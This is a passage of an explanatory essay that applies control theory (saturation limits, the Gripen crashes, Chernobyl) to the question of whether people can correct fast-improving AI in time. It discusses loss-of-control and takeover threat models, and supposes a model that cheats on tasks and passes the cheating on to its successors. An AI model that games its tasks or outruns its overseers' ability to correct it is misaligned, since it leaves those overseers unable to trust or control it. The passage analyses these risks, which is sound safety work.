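If the controller has unlimited information and strength, the average growth factor doesn't matter. The controller can cancel a known growth factor of 1,000 per step, but not an unpredictable part with a standard deviation of 1.1. Suppose the growth factor a(t) averages 2. If it is 1.5 or 2.5 with equal chances, the controller cancels the 2 and the size of the system's deviation halves at every step, whichever value comes up. If it is 0.5 or 3.5 with equal chances, the same correction makes the deviation 1.5 times as large at every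 step.

In the second case the controller could gamble on the lower value and push back with 0.5 times x. This would bring the deviation to zero half of the time and triple it the other half. The deviation would usually be small, but its mean square would grow 4.5-fold per step. As with lossy links, whether the controller succeeds depends on how much rare, large deviations matter.

Acting more often can help, because what matters is how much the growth varies between corrections. Suppose the growth factor has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.44 per step, which is too much for the controller to keep the mean square bounded. If the growth consists of two independent, equally uncertain halves and the controller can act between them, each half has a variance of only 0.56, and the mean square stays bounded. Reacting faster within a step doesn't help unless the controller also acts more often.

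Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, found this limit while looking for the controller with the lowest total cost for a system with uncertain parameters. They showed that over an unlimited time no such controller exists once the uncertainty exceeds a calculable threshold.

Uncertainty about the correction has a similar effect. Suppose the growth factor is a known number a, but each correction takes effect with a random strength whose standard deviation is a fraction r of its mean. Minimising the expected square of the state as before multiplies it by a²r²/(1 + r²) per step, which is below 1 only if r² is less than 1/(a² − 1). So r must be below 58 percent for a state that doubles between corrections, and below 10 percent for one that grows tenfold. The known growth does matter here, because a faster instability calls for larger corrections, which bring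 larger errors.

These calculations assume that the controller sees x exactly. In *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) asked whether a fixed number of bits per step is enough when a(t) has no upper limit. Earlier schemes sent longer messages whenever the growth was exceptionally large, which is impossible if every message has the same fixed length. They proved that some finite number of bits is enough whenever σ² is below 1, provided that extreme values of the growth factor and the disturbance are rare enough (each needs a finite moment slightly above the fourth). Their controller normally receives a rounded value of x and pushes back with μ times that value. If x jumps out of the expected range, the sender transmits a special emergency message, and the controller only widens the range until it contains x again. The proof doesn't give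 the smallest number of bits that is enough.

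## What happens when corrections are limited in strength?

The limits on delay and information apply even to a controller with unlimited strength, but real corrections have a maximum size and speed. A control surface on a wing can turn only so far and so quickly, and a control rod in a reactor can only be inserted fully. A correction that has reached its maximum size or speed is said to be saturated. A stable system usually recovers despite saturation because deviations shrink by themselves, but an unstable system recovers only if the deviation is small enough. A short calculation gives the limit.

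### The recoverable region

Take one quantity x that diverges at rate p, and a correction u that can be no larger than U in either direction:

x′ = p x + u.

If x is above U/p, the instability pushes it up at a rate p x, which is more than U, so x keeps rising even under the strongest possible correction, and the gap widens as it rises. If x is positive but below U/p, the strongest correction outweighs the instability and x shrinks. The same holds for negative x, so the recoverable region is the set of deviations smaller than U/p in magnitude. This doesn't depend on how the controller chooses u, so it applies to every controller, including one that learns, has unlimited computation and sees x exactly.

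Recovery is slow near the edge. Under a full push, a deviation halfway to the edge takes one doubling time to return to zero, one at 90 percent of the edge takes 3.3, and one at 99 percent takes 6.6. During recovery, the controller has no strength left to counter a second disturbance. A steady disturbance of size w permanently uses up w of the controller's strength, so the region shrinks to (U − w)/p.

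Delay shrinks the region further. If the controller does nothing for a time d after the deviation appears, x grows by a factor of e^(pd), and it must still be below U/p at the end. So the controller can recover only deviations smaller than

(U/p) e^(−pd).

Each doubling time of delay halves the region from which the system can be recovered. Doubling the strength of the correction doubles that region, so it makes up for exactly one more doubling time of delay. Making up for ten doubling times would take a correction 1,024 times as strong.

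For a stick with its mass at the top, the part of the motion that grows is θ + θ′/p, where θ is the lean and θ′ is its rate of change. This quantity obeys the same kind of equation. If the hand can accelerate at no more than a, it can save the stick only while this quantity is below about a/g radians, whatever the length of the stick. A hand that can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared can therefore save any stick that starts motionless at a lean of less than about 17 degrees, as long as the hand reacts at once and has room to move. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the limit drops to about 7 degrees for a 1-metre stick and to less than 1 degree for a 10-centimetre one. Stein gives the general argument that, in any linear system, a bounded correction has only a bounded effect along the direction in which the system diverges, so a large enough deviation along that direction can't be corrected.

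### Corrections that cannot move fast enough

Many corrections reach a speed limit before they reach their maximum size. A control surface that swings back and forth through an angle A on either side, at frequency ω, has a peak speed of Aω. If its maximum speed is R, it can follow the swing only up to a frequency of R/A. Stein therefore describes a speed limit as a loss of available bandwidth for large movements.

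The table shows the effect for a hypothetical control surface that moves at up to 60 degrees per second, on an aircraft that, like the X-29, diverges at 6 radians per second. The last column gives the lowest peak of S from Stein's formula, using the reduced bandwidth. The formula assumes a linear loop, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

| Swing to each side | Surface can follow up to | Lowest peak of S |
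|---|---|---|
| 1.5° | 40 rad/s | 1.6 |
| 3° | 20 rad/s | 2.6 |
| 6° | 10 rad/s | 6.6 |
| 10° | 6 rad/s | 23 |

A control surface that cannot keep up also moves late. Suppose the controller commands a sine wave that would require twice the surface's maximum speed. The surface moves at full speed towards the commanded position and reverses only when it meets the command coming back. Its motion is a triangular wave that peaks 38 degrees late and about a fifth lower than the command. If the command requires about 2.2 times the maximum speed, the lag reaches 45 degrees. *Phase compensation of rate limiters in unstable aircraft* (Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson, 1996) gives 45 degrees as the typical phase margin of a modern unstable fighter, so this lag uses up the whole margin.

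This lag is absent when the movements are small, so a small test cannot reveal it. Stein simulated a controller for the X-29 with speed limits on the control surfaces and gave it step commands of several sizes. Small commands produced normal responses, although the aircraft overshot by about 100 percent because its margins were thin. Larger commands drove the surfaces to their maximum speed, and the surfaces' motion became triangular. Commands only slightly larger than these made the aircraft diverge. He concluded that engineers have to limit the operator's commands and check that the worst outside disturbance cannot push the system out of the region where it can recover.

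When a pilot is part of the loop, the result is often a pilot-induced oscillation, in which each correction arrives so late that it adds to the swing it was meant to stop. A US study published by National Academies Press describes the onset of these oscillations under speed or position limits as "cliff-like". Klyde and Mitchell explain in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations* that the powered actuators that move control surfaces made aircraft behave less linearly, mainly because hardware and software limit how fast the actuators can move. According to AGARD's *Flight Vehicle Integration Panel Workshop on Pilot Induced Oscillations* (1995), control surfaces at their speed limit played a part in every catastrophic case. The workshop's historical review added that pilots often do not recognise the oscillation while they are in it, and that people used to blame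 "ham handed" pilots. The workshop's speakers called these oscillations a failure of the design process.

### The first Gripen crash

The JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter built by Saab, is unstable in pitch. Stein put its divergence rate at about half the X-29's, so a deviation doubles in roughly a quarter of a second. The prototype first flew on 9 December 1988. On 2 February 1989, as it came in to land from its sixth flight, it began to swing violently from side to side, according to *The Gripen*, an account by the Swedish aviation museum Aeroseum. The test pilot, Lars Rådeström, tried to break off the landing and crashed. He escaped with a broken elbow.

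The control hardware had worked. In his lecture ten months later, Stein relied on press reports that the control laws had become unstable when the surfaces reached their speed limits, and he later noted that the investigation had confirmed this. Participants at AGARD's workshop heard that people had identified the potential problem before the first flight but that nobody had acted on the warning in time. A parliamentary commission found that the government should have told parliament more clearly about the control system's problems in the years before the crash, according to *Positivt innehåll* (1994) in the air force magazine FV-Nytt. Saab and the US company Calspan changed the software and tested it on a modified NT-33A, an older jet. Test flights resumed 15 months after the accident, according to the encyclopedia article *Saab JAS 39 Gripen*.

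### Six seconds over Stockholm

On 8 August 1993 Rådeström flew the first production Gripen in a display over central Stockholm. Sweden's accident investigation board (Statens haverikommission) used the on-board recorders to reconstruct the flight in its *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993).

The pilot was finishing a slow left-hand circle at about 300 kilometres per hour, slightly lower and with the nose slightly higher than the display programme allowed. Beyond a set angle between wing and airflow, the aircraft switched off its automatic roll trim, so he was holding the stick 2 degrees to the right to keep the bank steady. To level the wings, he moved the stick about as far as he had in that morning's rehearsal. Because the stick started 2 degrees to the right, it briefly reached its maximum, and the aircraft rolled with about 25 percent more acceleration than he was used to and went past level.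 He pushed the stick left and forward to correct, and the control surfaces began to move at their maximum speed.

From then on the aircraft responded later and later to the stick. It rolled back past level the other way while the nose sank to 7 degrees below the horizon. Rådeström pulled the stick back hard. The Gripen's computers stabilise it with the same surfaces the pilot steers with, and because of the accumulated delay they were commanding the same movement at that moment, so the nose shot up. To stop it, the stabilising system needed more deflection than the surfaces could give, and the aircraft stalled although Rådeström now held the stick fully forward. He lost control about 2.5 seconds after the roll began, ejected at 6.2 seconds and landed unhurt. The aircraft fell on Långholmen, an island in the city, where about 15 people reported injuries. Most were minor, but one woman spent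 about three weeks in hospital with burns.

The aircraft had a warning light for when its control surfaces were moving at maximum speed. To avoid false alarms, someone had delayed all the aircraft's warnings by about a second without analysing how the delay would affect each one. The light came on when the aircraft was already out of control.

The first crash had not led to a full exploration of the limits. In simulator tests before the accident, an engineer made a Gripen stall with a few maximum stick movements, and a test pilot repeated this, though less easily. The team judged the margin sufficient because no pilot would fly like that, and marked the report "No action". Statens haverikommission called the judgement reasonable but thought the known link between surface speed and oscillation should have led to deeper analysis. Saab's own simulations of landings in turbulence had shown that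 once the wing surfaces spent more than about 2 percent of the time moving at maximum speed, pilots rated the handling worse than 8 on a scale where 10 means loss of control.

The simulator was also a less demanding test than real flight. Saab had compared landings in both at similar turbulence, and all three test pilots moved the stick less in the simulator. One scored 24 for stick activity in flight and 7 in the simulator. The production aircraft was more than 10 percent lighter than the test aircraft, and its stick was easier to move and allowed a larger roll command than the version used to approve the software. The investigators believed that these differences together contributed to the crash.

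### Giving the pilot less

An unstable aircraft must always keep some of its control surfaces' movement in reserve for stabilisation, but the Gripen let the pilot use up that reserve. French engineers working on the Rafale, a comparable unstable fighter, told the Swedish investigators that they had replayed recorded stick movements through the whole range of flight conditions to find every case that came near a physical limit, then restricted the pilot's commands in software. As a result, the Rafale does not carry out the pilot's commands in some situations, and the French accepted the loss of peak performance.

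Saab took a similar course. Its next software, P11, contained 11 filters that, according to FlightGlobal, limited the effect of the stick as the surfaces approached their maximum speed and removed the lag when the pilot quickly reversed direction. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson, both Saab engineers, describe software limiters that keep commands within what the hydraulics can follow. A software limiter also delays the signal when it saturates, so they added compensation for the lag. Stein had warned after the first crash that such repairs have a drawback. A control law designed for a lower bandwidth corrects less well, and Bode's integral makes the loss larger for an unstable aircraft. The redesign nevertheless worked, and Saab had delivered 30 aircraft by 1996. Månsson (2024), a Saab engineer, notes in *Influence of Control Power Rate on High-Alpha Roll Manoeuvrability* that traditional methods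 for sizing control surfaces seldom consider how fast the surfaces must move.

### Chernobyl as a control problem

On 26 April 1986, reactor 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. Two workers died that night, and 28 plant staff and firefighters died of radiation sickness in the months after, according to UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee on the effects of radiation. In 2005 a group of UN agencies estimated that radiation-induced cancer might eventually kill up to about 4,000 of the people most exposed. Stein's "hundreds of people dead" matches neither the 30 early deaths nor the 4,000 estimate.

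Stein used the accident as his main example of a saturated controller. The reactor, of a type called RBMK, was a large block of graphite with about 1,600 tubes running through it. The tubes held uranium fuel, and water flowed through them and boiled. Uranium atoms split and release neutrons, which split further atoms, mostly after something has slowed them down. In most reactors the cooling water does the slowing, so the reaction weakens when the water boils away. In an RBMK the graphite does it, and the water mainly absorbs neutrons. More steam in the tubes means less absorption and a stronger reaction, which produces more steam. (Stein attributed the effect to water being the better moderator, the material that slows neutrons, which gets the physics wrong but leaves the feedback the same.)

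At full power, 3,200 megawatts of heat, other effects outweighed this feedback and the reactor was stable. At low power it was unstable. The test was meant to show whether a turbine coasting to a stop could power the cooling pumps until the emergency diesels started. It called for at least 700 megawatts, but the power accidentally fell to 30. The operators could raise it only to 200, by pulling out nearly all the control rods, which absorb neutrons. According to Stein, only six to eight rods remained in the core.

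When the operators cut off steam to the turbine, the pumps it drove slowed down and steam built up in the tubes. The automatic power controller pushed in all its rods at full speed. Stein judged that this was too little and too slow, as in the X-29 simulation. The power rose to an estimated 100 times the rated maximum, and steam pressure blew the cover plate off the reactor. From the final rise, Stein estimated a divergence rate of 1.5 to 2 radians per second, which means the power doubled every 0.35 to 0.46 seconds. The emergency rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in, partly because the water in their narrow channels slowed them down. That is 39 to 52 doubling times, although properly placed rods would have begun to reduce the power long before they were fully in.

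### What investigators found out later

Stein drew on a seminar about the Chernobyl accident, and early accounts relied on what Soviet officials told a meeting in Vienna in 1986. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers later revised their first report in light of new evidence. The revision, IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7, puts more of the blame on the reactor's design, above all on the control rods.

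Most rods had a graphite section below the absorbing part, to keep water out of the channel when the rod was up. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite first pushed out that water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the bottom of the core became stronger. A Soviet commission's findings, reproduced by the IAEA, include calculations for the whole emergency system. With the equivalent of about 30 rods in the core, an emergency shutdown strongly reduced the reaction. With 15, it had only a weak effect for the first six seconds, and with 7 it strengthened the reaction for the first eight seconds.

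The operators pressed the shutdown button at 01:23:40. In Nuclear Engineering International's timeline, alarms for a runaway power rise came on three seconds later, and the operating log records that the rods stopped before reaching the bottom. Some analysts think the slowing pumps and boiling water alone started the runaway, while others think the rods did. The IAEA report says that nobody knows for certain, but that the rods were probably a decisive factor. If the rods were strengthening the reaction during the final rise, Stein's estimate of the divergence rate includes their effect, and the instability that the automatic controller faced beforehand may have been slower.

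Withdrawing the rods shrank the recoverable region through every term in its formula. It raised p, because steam strengthened the reaction more when fewer rods were in the core. It lowered U, because rods at the very top had little effect when they began to move. It also lengthened d from a fraction of a second to several seconds, during which the correction acted in the wrong direction. The operators thought the minimum number of rods was a rule for keeping the power evenly distributed, and did not know that it affected the reactor's stability. The computer that calculated the current number took 10 to 15 minutes and was about 50 metres from the control desk. Designers had known about the rods' reverse effect since tests at another plant, Ignalina, in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised changes, but made none.

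### Switching off a critical controller

Stein's second basic fact was that an unstable system depends on its controller at every moment. The model above shows how long such a system can go without one. If nothing corrects it, a deviation that starts 1 percent of the way to the edge of the recoverable region reaches the edge in 6.6 doubling times. That would take 0.8 seconds for the X-29 and almost four years for a quantity whose deviation grows at a rate of 0.1 per month. Switching the controller back on after that doesn't help. Deviations in a stable system shrink without correction, so it has no such deadline.

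Stein thought Chernobyl showed the danger of switching off safety circuits. Before the test, operators had disabled automatic trips, the circuits that shut the reactor down when a measurement goes out of range. He argued that there would have been time to save the plant if the trips had been in place. He also blamed the designers for relying on written rules against running at low power and for letting operators bypass the safety circuits by hand.

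The IAEA disagrees with the first part. The operators had blocked the turbine trip 40 minutes before the test, in line with the plant's procedures, and given the position of the rods, that trip might only have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier. A second trip, on the water level in the steam drums, remained active at a lower setting, and the automatic power controller ran until the end. So the blocked trips probably did not cause the disaster. The operators had already removed most of the reactor's ability to shut down by withdrawing the rods, so no circuit could have triggered an adequate correction.

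The complaint about the designers is better supported, and the facts are worse than Stein believed. No rule, even on paper, prohibited steady operation below 700 megawatts. Operators could disable some protections by connecting wires to accessible terminals, and the procedures sometimes allowed it. The IAEA also criticised the design for relying on staff to act quickly to prevent a runaway, because automatic systems should act as soon as safety is seriously threatened. After the accident, the Soviet authorities set the 700-megawatt minimum, required two keys to bypass the emergency protection and barred operators from bypassing it while the reactor was producing power. They also added fixed absorbers to weaken the effect of steam, and replaced the rods with ones that left no water beneath the graphite and took 12 seconds instead of 18 to go in.

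## Who says that human correction of AI must meet a speed requirement?

The IAEA criticised Chernobyl's designers for relying on staff to act quickly enough to prevent a runaway. Several writers now worry that AI systems that think and change quickly may similarly leave people no time to correct them. Some only compare the speed of people with that of machines. Others borrow from control theory or from cybernetics, the older study of control in machines, animals and organisations. Nobody appears to have proved a version of Bode's integral or the data-rate theorem for people overseeing AI, so for now the speed requirement rests on analogy.

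### A chief executive at one-fiftieth speed

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, illustrates the speed requirement in his essay *Control Inversion* (2025) with a CEO who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of their own fast-growing company. While the CEO thinks for an hour, two days pass at the company, and during a night's sleep, almost 17 days pass. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, retells the story in *Import AI 435* (2025) and finds it "quite persuasive". In his retelling, the employees mean well but can't keep waiting for a boss who is so slow and often absent, so they find ways around the CEO and take over more and more decisions. The factor of 50 is only an illustration. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre suggested that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster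 than humans.

Aguirre defines control as people's ability to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. The CEO loses these abilities without any rebellion, because of limited information, slowness and diverging goals. Aguirre also cites results from control theory and computer science, but a theorem applies to human oversight only if oversight meets the theorem's conditions.

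In control theory, a ratio of speeds means little without a divergence rate p, the rate at which deviations grow. Suppose the company drifts from the CEO's wishes, and corrections arrive after a delay d. If pd is 0.1 for a CEO at normal speed, a deviation grows by about 10 percent before a correction arrives. If pd is 5 for the slow CEO, the deviation grows 148-fold. A controller that only pushes back in proportion to the last deviation it saw fails once pd reaches 1, so the slow CEO could not keep the company on course that way. But if the company tends to return to its course by itself, even a very slow CEO may do well enough.

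The CEO could also order the company to stop and wait for approval, and then nothing would drift during the delay. Aguirre answers that competition and the drawbacks of waiting push people to delegate. His argument therefore depends on those pressures at least as much as on speed.

### The reactor comparison

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, compare AI with a nuclear reactor. They use Chernobyl to show that an engineering problem is unforgiving when it involves a process that feeds on itself, can move faster than people can react, and has a narrow margin between working and exploding.

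Reactor physics shows how small a change can make a system too fast for its operator. When uranium atoms split, about 0.65 percent of the neutrons appear seconds late, rather than within a fraction of a millisecond. If each generation of neutrons is 0.1 percent larger than the one before, the reaction needs the late neutrons to grow, and the power takes more than half a minute to double. If the excess is 0.75 percent, the reaction can grow without them. In a graphite reactor, where a generation lasts roughly a thousandth of a second, p is then about 1 radian per second and the power doubles in 0.7 seconds. An operator who could easily keep up at the lower excess would be far too slow at the higher one.

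AI development might have a similar threshold, beyond which AI systems improve their successors without waiting for people. But reactor physicists can measure how many neutrons are late and calculate the threshold before they build anything. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI, and the book uses the reactor as a warning without deriving a threshold for AI from it.

### Loops without rates

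Safety engineers use language closer to that of control theory. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method that treats accidents as failures of control instead of failures of parts. In its basic loop, the controller is a person, such as an employee of the company that runs an AI service, and the plant includes the AI. The paper lists ways each part of the loop could fail. A person's way of choosing corrections can fail because nobody set safety limits, because the limits are inadequate, because the organisation depends too much on the AI to intervene, or because people relaxed the limits after a lucky period without accidents. The other cause listed is "Control algorithm is too slow", for which the paper cites Aguirre.

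Barrett and colleagues explain that a person who cannot react in time has to predict, and that predictions about a complex, fast AI may be poor. This agrees with a result from control theory that a predictor's tolerance for errors in its model halves for each doubling time added to the delay. Barrett and colleagues don't calculate a rate. They also leave out AI systems that improve themselves, and say it is an open question whether the method applies to artificial general intelligence. Their entry gives safety analysts something to check, but doesn't show that people are too slow.

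In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) start from a principle of cybernetics, W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety (1956), which holds that a controller needs a wide enough range of responses to counter whatever disturbs the system. Chin and colleagues count time as part of that range. If a thermostat takes several hours to register a change, the room gets too cold. If a guard sees a door only once every three minutes, an intruder has two and a half minutes to force it. A controller can also fail because too many small disturbances arrive together, as when a company that can handle one complaint receives a thousand. A slow controller can fail in these ways even if the system is stable, because the harm happens between two checks.

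They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could stay in control of what they care about, such as the food supply, without commanding every AI system. They could also lose control of the food supply because AI disrupts it, even if no AI takes control of it. The plant in this example is the food supply, so the speed of AI improvement matters only as far as it affects how fast the food supply can go wrong.

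### Counting responses

The online essay *Requisite Variety* uses Ashby's law to count the responses a controller needs. It defines requisite variety as the size of the smallest set of responses that includes a working response to each disturbance. If eight disturbances each need a different response, the controller needs eight responses, and choosing among them takes up to three bits of information. The essay applies this to a group of people who monitor an advanced AI in real time. It concludes that, even if the AI reports truthfully, people must raise their cognitive "throughput" or surrender control.

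This argument is the closest of these to the data-rate theorem, but Ashby's law is about the number of disturbances, whereas the theorem is about how fast errors grow. Controlling one quantity whose error keeps doubling takes only slightly more than one bit per doubling time, however many decisions the AI makes in that time. Controlling a thousand independent quantities whose errors each double every month takes more than a thousand bits a month. Human throughput is therefore a serious limit only if AI can go wrong in many independent, self-reinforcing ways, and nobody has counted those ways.

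Two other works argue that control may be impossible altogether. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) lists control theory and cybernetics among the many fields that AI safety draws on, but its central claim is that people's control over an AI shrinks as the AI becomes more capable and autonomous, which would hold for a slow AI too. *The Control Problem Unsolved or Unsolvable*, another online essay, argues from the limits of feedback loops that the problem may have no solution. One commenter accepted that machines might in the long run favour lifeless environments, which suit them physically, but did not think this was logically necessary and thought that the claim of proof weakened the essay.

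### An inequality between two times

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the worry as a formula:

τ_capability < τ_response.

The left side is the typical interval between consequential changes to AI systems in use. The right side is the time people need to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the inequality does not show that safeguards fail. Existing restrictions may already cover a change, developers may postpone deployment until the response is ready, and the size of changes matters as well as their frequency.

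The inequality alone implies little. Suppose a company changes its system every month and needs three months to respond to each change. If separate teams work in parallel, three changes are always awaiting a response, and the number never rises. If one team handles the changes in turn, it has dealt with four of the twelve after a year, and the backlog grows by eight a year. This is a real problem, but the growth is steady rather than exponential. The theorems about unstable systems become relevant only if uncorrected faults produce further faults. The important comparison is then between the response time and the doubling time of the faults, not the interval between changes.

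Sienicki and Sienicki are equally careful about a second formula, for the gap between AI's capability and people's capacity to control it. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control, but neither quantity has an agreed unit. The gap may leave an adequate margin even as it widens, or be unsafe even if it stays constant.

### Does a person have to be in the fast loop?

Computers, not the pilot, stabilised the X-29. The speed requirement applies to whatever closes the loop, which need not be a person.

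*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control means technical and operational measures that act before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight is mostly review after the fact, or policy and governance, and it can prevent a failure only by triggering some form of control. Some systems, such as a car's fuel injection, run too fast for a person to watch and intervene, so engineers set limits in advance. Manheim and Homewood write that such limits may be the only workable strategy for fast systems, though they can be harder to get right than having a person approve each output.

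Someone has to specify beforehand the system and all the situations in which the limits must hold. Engineers can do this for a fuel injector, but Manheim and Homewood consider it impossible with present methods for a general AI system whose surroundings and range of actions keep changing. A slow supervisor can compensate by knowing more in advance, much as a controller with a long delay can compensate with an accurate model, but nobody has that knowledge yet for general AI systems.

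Two of their other examples show that speed is not always the main problem. When a language model changes the code of a complex program, watching it in real time achieves little even if it works slowly, because the program's developers often don't understand what the change will do. When a bank discovers a fraud later, it can sometimes reverse the payment, so a late correction is good enough in those cases, but speed matters most where harm grows or cannot be undone.

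### Collingridge's dilemma

The worry that correction will come too late is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma. People could easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify the change. By the time those effects are obvious, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive and slow.

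Collingridge did not use control theory, and his dilemma doesn't require an unstable system. Suppose a fault stays the same size, but the strongest correction people can apply, U, shrinks at a rate q as dependence grows. The total correction they can still apply is then U/q, and they can remove the fault completely only if it is smaller than that limit. If q is 0.1 per month and the fault starts at 1 percent of the limit, people have 46 months to begin correcting it. If the fault also grows at a rate of 0.1 per month, the limit falls to U divided by the sum of the two rates, and a fault that starts at 1 percent of this lower limit leaves them 23 months. So growing dependence on AI could impose a deadline even if errors in AI systems don't grow by themselves.

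Collingridge doubted that better forecasting could solve the dilemma, because people make decisions about new technologies in ignorance. He advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can find a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it without great expense. In control theory terms, he wanted to shorten the correction delay and keep U large, neither of which requires an estimate of the divergence rate.

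### Reasons to expect enough time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise that people have to keep pace with AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from adopting them. Methods may improve quickly, but organisations have to change their work, rules and habits before they can use them, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, which would leave institutions time to adapt.

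Narayanan and Kapoor also object to picturing control as a contest between an unaided person and a machine. Audits, automatic monitoring, restricted permissions and fail-safes all let people direct systems that are faster than they are, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of such oversight. In control theory's terms, they are claiming that p is small where harm would occur, and that tools can shorten d. The argument is weakest for the companies that develop AI, because they can use a new model in their own research almost as soon as they have trained it, without waiting for anybody else to reorganise.

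*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) gives a different reason to expect delay. Even a superintelligent system would start from the knowledge of its time and need experiments to learn more about the physical world, and significant breakthroughs take months to years. The paper calls this an "explosion in slow motion". In its simulations, mandatory authorisation steps slow more intelligent systems disproportionately, because those systems spend little time on fruitless searches that could overlap with the wait.

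Suppose, for illustration, that a discovery takes a person 90 days of thought and 10 days of experiment. An AI that thinks 50 times faster needs 1.8 days of thought and the same 10 days of experiment, so it is only 8.5 times faster overall. If both must also wait 30 days for approval, the AI takes 41.8 days and the person takes 130, so the AI is about three times faster. However, the wait helps only if institutions can enforce it, and the need for experiments does little to slow software research, which mostly needs computing time.

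Some people hope to build AI that needs less correction, rather than correct it faster. If an AI reliably wanted what people want, small deviations would die away on their own, as they do in a stable system. Aguirre argues that even perfect alignment would not give people meaningful control over a system they could no longer follow. He leaves open one technical route, in which developers mathematically prove properties of their systems and extend the systems' capabilities gradually, but he thinks this would require reversing nearly all current priorities.

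### What a proof would need

To turn any of these arguments into a theorem, someone would have to name the quantity that drifts, show that its drift grows in proportion to its size, and measure the rate in the same units of time as the correction delay. Even choosing the quantity is hard. A released model whose internal settings are fixed does not drift between versions, although the way people use it may. Self-amplifying growth is more likely in the process that produces successive models, where each generation of AI helps to build the next. Burtsev's 2026 model covers part of this process, namely whether a gain in AI research ability grows or fades over successive development cycles.

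## Is AI development unstable in the technical sense?

The theorems about unstable systems need a state that numbers can describe, a desired value for that state, a deviation that grows by itself, a sensor, and an actuator (the part that applies the correction). The X-29 had all five. AI development has only a loose counterpart for each:

| Needed | X-29 | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| State | Pitch angle and its rate of change | How often, and how badly, AI systems act against people's wishes |
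| Desired value | The pilot's command | No agreed value |
| Deviation that grows | Doubles in 0.12 seconds | Possibly faults that models pass on to their successors |
| Sensor | Gyroscopes and accelerometers | Tests, audits and monitoring |
| Actuator | Canards, flaps and strakes | Retraining, filters, and delaying or withdrawing a model |

Whether faults in AI systems grow by themselves matters most. If they don't, AI development is stable, even if it is badly run, and the speed requirements for unstable systems don't apply to it.

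### Fast growth is not instability

AI's rapid progress does not by itself make its development unstable, because steady exponential growth can be very fast without amplifying relative deviations from its expected course. Suppose AI capability, on some scale, grows tenfold every year, and a lucky discovery puts one developer 1 percent ahead of its expected course. A year later, the lead is ten times larger in absolute units, but it is still 1 percent because the expected level has also grown tenfold.

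If a model cheats on 1 percent of its tasks and people give it ten times as many tasks, there will be ten times as much cheating. That is worse for them, but the cheating rate is still 1 percent. The rate grows by itself only if a cheating model makes its successor more likely to cheat, for example by helping to write the successor's training data. If each generation's cheating rate is m times the previous one's, and a new generation arrives every T months, the divergence rate p is ln(m)/T. With m = 1.3 and T = 6, p is 0.044 per month, and the cheating rate doubles every 16 months. With m = 0.8, the cheating rate shrinks with each generation, however fast capability is growing.

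Two models from 2026 describe parts of this process. One covers gains in research ability, the other covers faults.

### Burtsev's threshold

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out when a small gain in AI research ability leads to larger gains later. His model follows a quantity x, the logarithm of how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. Each time the cost halves, x rises by 0.69. The outcome depends on four numbers:

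- a, how strongly a gain in x would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way
- χ, the fraction of that effect that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the next system
- σ, how quickly further progress gets harder as x rises
- τ, the delay before a gain comes back as higher research productivity

Suppose x is rising at speed v and something pushes it ahead of its course by a small amount ξ. Then

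ξ′(t) = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t − τ).

The term with σ shrinks the lead, because a developer that is ahead reaches the harder problems sooner. The term with a enlarges it, because better AI does better research one cycle later. Trying a solution of the form e^(λt) gives

λ = vσ (R_AI e^(−λτ) − 1), with R_AI = χa/σ.

R_AI is the recursive reproduction number. If it is above 1, some positive λ solves the equation and the lead grows. If it is exactly 1, λ = 0 solves the equation and the lead stays the same size. If it is below 1, every solution decays. For example, a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2 give an R_AI of 0.75, so the lead fades.

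The speed v multiplies both terms, so more money, staff or computing power can speed up progress without moving the threshold. Burtsev concludes that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that AI research has crossed the threshold.

Here the amplification is delayed and the damping acts at once, whereas in a control loop the correction is delayed. A longer development cycle therefore slows growth but cannot change whether growth occurs.

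The delay also sets a speed limit. If research is very fast, vσ is very large, and the equation can hold only if R_AI e^(−λτ) is almost 1. So λ approaches ln(R_AI)/τ. With an R_AI of 2 and a six-month cycle, that is 1.39 per year, and the lead doubles every six months. Slower research gives slower growth at the same R_AI:

| vσ, per year | λ, per year | The lead doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 0.077 | 9 years |
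| 1 | 0.53 | 16 months |
| 5 | 1.0 | 8 months |
| Very large | 1.39 | 6 months |

The top row uses the starting values of Burtsev's reference scenario, in which AI would reach human-level ability in 2050 without any feedback. A system can therefore be well above the threshold for years before anyone can tell its behavior apart from ordinary progress.

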